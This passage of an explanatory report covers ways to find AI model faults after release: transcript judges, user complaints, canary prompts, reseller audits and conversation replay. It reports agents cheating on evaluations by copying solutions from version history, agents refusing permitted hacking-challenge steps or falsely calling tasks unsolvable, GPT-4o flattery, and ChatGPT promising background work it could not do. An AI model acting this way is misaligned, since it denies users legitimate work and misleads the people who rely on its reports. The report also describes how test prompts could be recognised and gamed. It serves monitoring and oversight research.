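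### From a broad question to a narrow one

Investigators often start with an open question and turn the answers into a rubric. Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, supports both stages. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a search in which a judge identifies the main failures in each transcript, groups them into categories and keeps splitting the categories until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. In an early demonstration, investigators asked whether GPT-4o ever did anything completely irrelevant to its task, and Docent returned ten examples in which the model had got stuck and begun to produce gibberish.

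Docent can also compare a failed run with successful runs on the same task. Transluce used this to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark. The comparison is a version of judging beside normal examples, with a baseline that closely matches the task. Each claim in the resulting report cites the runs behind it, so a reviewer can check the claim.

A search for the causes of failure can miss agents that cheat successfully, because their runs count as successes and become part of the baseline. Transluce advises users to define "failure" or "regression" precisely, which makes the search more accurate but less open-ended. Once users find a behaviour, Transluce recommends refining a judge to measure how common it is.

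Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs, is geared more towards defined questions. It runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts in parallel. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a scanner turns a chosen part of a transcript into a readable result, such as whether the model refused the task. Some scanners search for fixed text, while others use a judge model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes an earlier AISI review of 6,390 test transcripts, which found refusals and faulty tool use that ordinary scores can hide.

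Dubois and colleagues suggest starting a Scout investigation with a request as broad as "identify any errors". In their worked example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. Reading some low-scoring transcripts showed that the agents were declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased differently, so the researchers wrote a judge prompt with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

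On 400 samples labelled by a member of the research team, the judge had an F1 of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred. This is an excellent result for a well-defined behaviour. More interestingly, when the researchers reviewed the judge's output, they found that some agents had given up while claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the computer environment was broken. They expanded their definition of an indirect refusal to include this, which they could do only because someone had read the transcripts.

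Another compromise is to give the judge a rubric with an extra category for anything the other categories don't cover. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it looked for cheating on its evaluations, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three judge models checked each transcript for known kinds of cheating and for an "other" kind. CAISI also gave them information about the intended solution, the sort of context that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked in the git-history test.

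Each CAISI judge gave its findings a confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results count only detections with an average of at least 5. Averaging filters out one judge's mistakes, but it may also filter out a real anomaly that only one judge flagged. If judges that flag nothing count as zero, a finding that one of three judges rates 10 averages only 3.3. Someone looking for new kinds of misbehaviour might do better to read the transcripts on which the judges disagree, which Dubois and colleagues recommend for finding unclear cases.

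## Reading users' reactions as a signal

A judge model can read the code in a transcript, but it usually can't see what happened when someone ran it, as the user often can. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives an example of a fault that would be hard to detect without the user's reply. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could mean either clearing some cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user wanted or suggesting a backup. The mistake only became apparent when the user ran the code, lost all their data and complained.

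People tend to react when a model fails them, so their reactions can reveal failures that nobody had described in advance. They may object, correct a detail, rephrase the request or give up. OpenAI's search for verbal tics in GPT-5.1, which found the goblin tic, began with complaints.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether users' reactions add anything to what a language model can work out alone. They had a model plant small errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the answers. It fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided, and 95.6% when it read a simulated user comment explaining the fix. On a smaller sample, a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised the figure to 89.7%.

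In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had the comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the fixed and unfixed answers in these cases and preferred the fixed one just 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as failures. Errors that a model can't find without help also seem hard for a judge to see, so a user's objection is probably most useful for catching these.

### How OpenAI searches for unhappy conversations

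Sheahan works at OpenAI, and the method runs on the company's own traffic.

1. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
2. A reasoning model acts as the judge and looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
3. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned, in other words contrary to what it should do for its users, that might have caused the change.
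4. For each problem, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence, describes the apparent effect on the user and gives a severity score from 0 (no misalignment) to 7.
5. Models group the findings and summarize each group, which shows which faults recur.

The question in step 3 doesn't name a particular fault. In one conversation it turned up, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't work in the background. The user waited for hours. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. Each offer was harmless by itself, and Sheahan considers the habit only a borderline breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. A rule-based check might well have missed it.

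The judge caught some cases by luck. It flagged one conversation because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in a message the user wanted ChatGPT to rewrite, which pleaded with someone else for a gift card. Requests for gift cards are common in romance scams.

Sheahan also compared the judges' findings for three models. The judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. Users and OpenAI's release notes had already reported these differences, so the results are evidence that the judges detect real differences, but less evidence that they can find unreported ones.

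There is little published data on error rates. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec. If, for example, mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then flagging every conversation in which mood worsens would produce false alarms 98% of the time and catch only 18% of all violations. The judge's second look can filter out false alarms, but it can't recover violations in conversations it never examined. Sheahan doesn't explain who or what identified the violations. If a judge did so after reading the user's angry replies, the anger may have made it more likely to find fault.

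OpenAI tested the judges on real traffic and on conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 had a higher F1 than the older o3, which had a higher F1 than o1. GPT-5's severity scores were also closer to those of human experts. Sheahan doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate. Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than in real traffic, which makes precision look better than it would be in use.

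### Ordinary dissatisfaction

Users object too often to treat each objection as a warning sign. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled users' messages by hand in two public collections of chats. In WildChat, which covers everyday use, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer in 30 of 34 conversations, compared with 43 of 74 in the other collection, which comes from a website where people test chatbots. Praise was rare, but the researchers' definition of negative feedback includes rewording a request and asking for more detail, which people also do when the model has done nothing wrong.

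GPT-4o-mini, a small model, detected only 36% of the messages that contained this feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. OpenAI's results suggest that newer models would do better.

Much of the feedback also concerns one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model classify real negative comments, and it labelled only 47.9% as relevant to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these labels.

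A provider therefore has to look for a rise in complaints or for a pattern in what they describe.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI examined their ratings and usage, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

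OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release evaluations tracked it. Testers were uneasy about the update while users approved of it, and OpenAI had to decide which to act on. It launched the update, and later described this as the wrong call.

Users' ratings had also helped cause the fault. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to earn good ones.

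The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday, about three days after the first users received the update, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It doesn't say how much of the evidence came from complaints.

Sheahan's method might have caught part of the problem. Users whose anger the model was feeding may well have sounded angrier as the conversation went on, but the judge would have found no sign of a problem in messages from users who enjoyed the compliments.

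### Three faults behind one wave of complaints

Providers have some reason to doubt users who say that a model has got worse. When users complained in August 2024 that Claude had become less helpful, Anthropic replied that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had not changed the model or the system that runs it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* mentions similar complaints about ChatGPT from the year before.

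Complaints made a year later were justified. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes dropped the top one.

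Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, and this slowed the investigation. A user who reported a bad answer therefore gave engineers a case they could examine.

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, which helps explain why the early reports were, as Anthropic put it, hard to distinguish from normal variation. If users complained about 5% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones, the fault would have raised the overall complaint rate from 5% to just 5.04%. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault worse. Two days later, it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, which would raise the complaint rate in the same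 example to 5.8%.

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes. In the example, sorting complaints by the server that produced each answer would show a complaint rate of 10% on the wrong servers and 5% on the others, however few requests were misrouted. This would have been especially useful because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. As a result, some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong, and their contradictory reports didn't point to a single cause.

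Detailed reports were more useful than the overall number of reports. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. After undoing the token-selection change for Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same fault and undid the change there too. It also turned one of the users' discoveries into a specification-based check by adding a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Developers can also use canary prompts to look for infrastructure faults without waiting for complaints.

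### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the problems to three changes to the product, each of which affected a different part of the traffic. The model and the API were sound this time.

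On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change within the product, so the cause was easy to identify. The company first tried making the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher level on 7 April.

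The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude increasingly worked without a record of why it had done things. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Others reported that their usage limits were running out too fast, which Anthropic believes the same bug caused. Grouping complaints by what they describe would probably have put these two kinds of report in separate clusters.

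The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Running that evaluation before release could have caught the fault.

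As in 2025, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither evaluations nor staff use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic says it could find and fix them because people sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### From fault to diagnosis

Anthropic mostly gives dates for its fixes, not its diagnoses, so the delays for Claude below end at the first fix, while the delay for GPT-4o ends on the day OpenAI recognised the problem.

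| Fault | Began | Recognised or first fixed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 and 18 days |
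| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The 34-day delay mostly reflects a product decision. Of the other cases, the routing fault had the longest delay, and it affected fewer than one request in a hundred at first. OpenAI recognised the flattery quickly, but it had released the update to all ChatGPT users and was watching for reactions to it. Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the word limits, which probably shortened the delay in that case.

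Users' reactions seem to work best as a signal when a failure is easy to see and the user knows enough to recognise it. This is mostly true of Claude Code's users, because a programmer can run the code, compare it with earlier work and send Anthropic an example that reproduces the fault. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine's side effects may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, and may react positively to it.

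### When nobody objects

People may even prefer the faulty behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some, and in others wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but a rating given straight after the answer can't reflect that.

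Liu and colleagues found that users in their data sometimes praised a model for going along with a harmful request, or to encourage it to continue. A provider that treated praise as a sign of good behaviour would count these responses as successes.

Users also disagree about flattery. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the discussions examined expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, while some users welcomed the validation and said it was good for their mental health. A count of complaints would therefore mostly measure how many users objected to the flattery, rather than how often it occurred.

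This method has the least evidence to work with when an agent runs unattended. Sheahan's judge relies on changes in the user's mood during the conversation, but someone who sets an agent a long task may write one message and return hours later. They can then react only to the finished result. If the agent copied its solution from the project's version history, as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the user may see working code and have no reason to object.

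## Repeating fixed test prompts over time

A canary prompt is a fixed prompt that a tester sends to a model repeatedly, such as every day, so that a change in its answers reveals a change in the system. Testers can use this method even when nobody objects to the model's answers. A canary prompt differs from a canary string, which dataset makers hide in their data to tell whether a model has trained on it, and from a canary release, in which a company gives new software to a few users first.

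Canary prompts don't require access to users' conversations, so outsiders can use them. The prompts also stay the same, so month-to-month shifts in users' interests don't affect the results. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, something must have changed in the model, its system prompt, or the software and hardware that run it.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

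A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token.

Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently, even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of research by Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the calculations. According to the lab, as quoted by Willison (2025), batch sizes vary with the load on the server, so other people's traffic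 can change the answer to a prompt. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Providers also spread requests across different hardware, which adds variation.

A single different answer therefore proves nothing. The tester needs several answers from each period and a statistical test to compare them.

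### Comparing samples of whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard two-sample problem. The tester compares a sample of the service's current answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. In their main experiments, the tester used 25 prompts, each a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long.

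The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes:

distance = (average similarity within the first sample) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If two answers match at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If answers from the same sample still match at 12 positions on average but answers from different samples match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

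With false alarms held to 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that had been quantized (their weights stored less precisely to save money) or watermarked (given a slight bias in word choice that makes their text identifiable later). More than half the time, the test also detected that a Llama model had received extra training on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject tends to shift a model's answers on others, so a canary prompt can detect a change unrelated to its own subject.

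### Tracking the probability of one token

A test that needs 250 answers is expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the prompt to a single letter and the answer to a single token. Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token, and the method tracks these values. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.20 means about 82%.

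1. Send the prompt "x", and ask for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Services that offer this return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat until there are enough answers from each of two periods. The main tests used ten per period.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period. If an answer's list omits a token, use the lowest value on that list, because the true value can't be higher.
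4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average those differences over all the tokens.

Suppose two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −2.10 in the first period, and −0.26 and −1.90 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.20, so the statistic is (0.06 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.13.

A permutation test checks whether 0.13 is more than ordinary fluctuation. It pools all 20 answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes the statistic. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the shuffled groups should often differ by as much as the original groups. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.13 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and a tester using the usual 5% threshold would conclude that something had changed.

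Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some versions further, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table compares the method with Model Equality Testing and with a simpler approach that tracks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
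| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. The $0.14 therefore pays for one request an hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect.

The method could often detect a single step of extra training. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

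The larger obstacle is access to log-probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to hundreds of endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. Only 23% of the endpoints that answered a test request also returned log-probabilities.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

B3IT, a later method from largely the same group, needs only the output tokens (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

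A model gives each token i a raw score z, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum, over all tokens j, of e^(zⱼ/T))

If two tokens tie for the highest score and the rest are far behind, each of the two has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises one of their scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to 50.25%, and noticing the change would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few answers would be enough.

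The theory expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the shift in the probabilities with the random variation in a sample. For a small change and two tied tokens, the squared ratio for one answer reduces to:

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = (change in the gap between the two scores)² / (4T²)

As the temperature falls towards zero, this ratio grows without limit for prompts where the top tokens are tied. If one token has a clear lead, the ratio falls to zero instead, because the model picks that token both before and after a small change. Lowering the temperature therefore makes tied prompts extremely sensitive, but it makes most prompts useless.

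Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but Chauvin and colleagues found many in practice and attribute them to rounding and variation between runs. B3IT finds them by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. A later check takes three new answers to each prompt and calculates a distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares of the answers. If two tokens each made up half the answers before and one now makes up all of them, the distance is 0.5.

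B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that used only output tokens, a temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for tied prompts on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts. Trying 2,000 and paying for extra reasoning on some models raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, based on the prices of a separate group of endpoints they monitored.

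### Changes at live services

These methods have found many changes that customers were otherwise unlikely to notice. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimizations that would alter the answers.

Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints over more than four months of hourly requests. All but three were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. B3IT found eight changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days.

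Most of these remain suspected changes because the providers haven't confirmed them. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier detections. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the eight changes that B3IT found, one matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

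The count of 37 may also be too low. For live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, partly to limit false alarms from testing every hour. The 1.0 threshold is much higher than the 0.13 in the earlier example, so many subtle changes would not have qualified. They also compared each 24-hour window only with the one before it, which could miss a gradual drift.

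Canary prompts have to be sent through the same product that people use, because some changes affect only one product. In three incidents in 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. According to a summary by Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Canary prompts sent through X might have revealed the alterations, but the same prompts sent to xAI's programming interface probably would not have.

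Providers' own labels are a poor substitute for testing. OpenAI's API has returned a code called `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded 69,600 of these codes over two months, using one prompt and fixed settings for six model names. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under its name. The codes also varied for dated model versions, which customers tend to treat as fixed. An alarm for every new code would go off constantly, whether or not the model's behaviour had changed. OpenAI's more recent documentation marks the field as deprecated.

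### What a detected change means

An alarm from a canary prompt shows that something changed, but the change may be a fault, an improvement or a move to another server. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends every model the same set of ordinary-language prompts. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The paper doesn't report that the answers got any worse.

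Stability Monitor makes 800 requests per check, each for a few tokens, and turns the answers into embeddings. It compares these with a baseline, using a distance and a permutation test much like those described above. It also accumulates evidence from successive checks, so a small but lasting change can eventually raise an alarm. In controlled tests, it detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

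The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that, on a coding benchmark, the distance between two services' answers explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The distance could be large even between two services that both failed nearly every task, because they failed in different ways.

Very sensitive tests are also little help when a company announces a new model. A test that can detect a single extra training step will flag every release, when customers already know that the model has changed and want to know how. In the goblin case, such a test would have shown that GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4, but not that the difference involved goblins.

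Measuring features that people can interpret can make an alarm more informative. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary across large samples of generated text. A shift towards more positive language at least suggests where to look. They developed the method mostly on models from the GPT-3 era, so it may not separate recent models as well. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. This seems the best use for it, since its alarms don't show how the model's behaviour has changed.

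### Checking resellers

A company that resells access to other companies' models may never have supplied the advertised model, in which case customers who compare its current outputs with its past ones are using the wrong baseline. *KBF* (2026) also notes that resellers frequently change their suppliers and settings, and therefore excludes log-probability tracking, B3IT and Stability Monitor from its comparison of reseller tests.

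Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a reseller's model with a trusted source of the advertised model, usually the developer's own service. Their five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, ask the model to choose from options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from one model to another. The researchers collect 1,000 reference answers to each prompt. An audit then needs only 50 answers to each prompt from the reseller, or 250 requests in total, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they priced.

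For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two services chose each option. The method then combines the five p-values, giving very small ones the most weight, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each for every other. On the four advertised models they examined more closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

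The audit was less reliable when the reseller supplied the right model with different settings. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often caused false accusations for some models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the audit accepted the service at least 69% of the time after any minor change. With DeepSeek Flash, it accepted the service no more than 1% of the time after moderate changes such as an instruction to give direct answers. The five prompts also failed to detect some changes the researchers had classed as large, under which both models passed every audit.

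The differences a test detects depend on what it compares. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, and accepted seven of nine live endpoints as matching their reference models. Model Equality Testing, which compares wording, accepted one, and a third test accepted two. At some endpoints, hidden system prompts had changed the wording but had little effect on tool choice. A company that runs agents might reasonably ignore such a change, but it could matter to one that publishes the model's text.

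A reseller can also replace the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. Small fractions are hard to detect from a few requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as in the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault, a B3IT check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. Miao and colleagues can estimate the replaced fraction, but in simulations with 250 answers and an even mix of two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points.

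### Choosing the prompts

Passing a test is weak evidence about how a model responds to prompts that the tester didn't send. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test does not certify that a service is faithful. Chauvin and colleagues point out that one-token tests can also miss changes later in an answer, since a provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token.

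Testers therefore need prompts that bring out the behaviours they care about. Gao and colleagues found more deviations with coding tasks and general instructions than with Wikipedia passages. A broad set might add requests for everyday advice, requests that the model should refuse, mistaken opinions that the model might endorse to flatter the user, and tasks that require tools. It should also include ordinary questions about plumbing or tax to catch something like the goblin habit.

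Covering more subjects takes fairly little extra testing, but detecting uncommon habits takes a lot. If a habit rises from 1% of answers to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% threshold. It may make sense to run the one-token test every hour and the broad set once a week, or whenever the one-token test raises an alarm.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) avoids using large public benchmarks as a source of prompts because they are expensive to run and models may have been trained on them. It also turns off web search so that the answers reflect the model's own knowledge. For a canary prompt, this also prevents the day's news from changing the answer.

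### When someone recognises the prompts

A provider could easily recognise the letter "x" arriving every hour from the same account. It could then send those requests to the old model and everyone else's to the new one, or store the old log-probabilities and return those. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and more damage to the provider's reputation than an undisclosed update would cause. These risks may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller.

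Providers can also make testing harder without changing any answers. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. This makes one-token tests more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues don't say why OpenAI introduced the rule.

A model may recognise a test prompt. If developers train a new version on a published set of canary prompts, that version may answer a question about flattery as it was trained to, but still flatter users in other conversations. This is less of a problem for a prompt like "x", which has no correct answer to learn.

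Ristea and Mavroudis recommend dividing the prompts into a public set, which lets others repeat the test, and a private set that changes over time. If the private prompts show a change in behaviour and the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also advise testers to vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the requests blend in with ordinary traffic. They accept that no set of prompts can expose a provider that has tuned its service to answer those prompts as it did before.

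The comparison between public and private prompts is only fair if the two sets are alike. If all the coding questions are private, a change in how the model codes will look like an attempt to deceive. Drawing both sets at random from the same pool would avoid this.

Ristea and Mavroudis don't say how often to rotate the private prompts. Replacing a prompt discards its history of answers, and the new prompt is useless until the tester has collected enough reference answers (50 per prompt for B3IT and 1,000 for Miao and colleagues' audit). Replacing a few prompts at a time, and running the new ones alongside the old at first, would preserve some continuity. The release of a new model is a natural time to retire prompts that it may have seen in training.

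B3IT may need new prompts after any change, because once an update breaks a prompt's tie, that prompt can no longer be used to detect later changes. Prompts that produce ties on one model are hardly more likely than others to do so on a different model. Finding new prompts and collecting their reference answers cost Chauvin and colleagues less than half a cent per endpoint. Stability Monitor keeps the same prompts after a change, which preserves its records but gives providers longer to learn to recognise them.

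## Replaying real conversations through a new version

Canary prompts cover only what the tester thought to ask. A provider that stores its users' conversations can test with their requests instead. It takes recent conversations with the old version of a model, removes the last answer from each, has the new version answer, and compares the two sets of answers. Both versions answer the same requests, so a shift in what people ask about can't cause a difference. If the provider also runs both versions in the same way, any difference comes from the model or from chance.

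Suppose a provider replays 1,000 conversations and checks which answers mention goblins.

| | New version mentions goblins | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version mentions goblins | 8 | 4 |
| Old version doesn't | 16 | 972 |

The old version mentions goblins in 12 answers and the new one in 24. The versions agree on whether to mention goblins in 980 conversations, so the evidence of a change comes from the other 20. In 16 of those, only the new version mentions them. If both versions were equally likely to mention goblins, each of the 20 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2% of the time.

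The old version should also be rerun on the same conversations. Its original answers came from the live product, and any difference between the product's software and the replay's would look like a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore compares two replays, one with each version. The old version's earlier answers remain in the conversation, however, and can still influence the new version. If one of them mentions a goblin, the new version may mention another just to continue the joke.

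### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The conversations covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The method has five steps.

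1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
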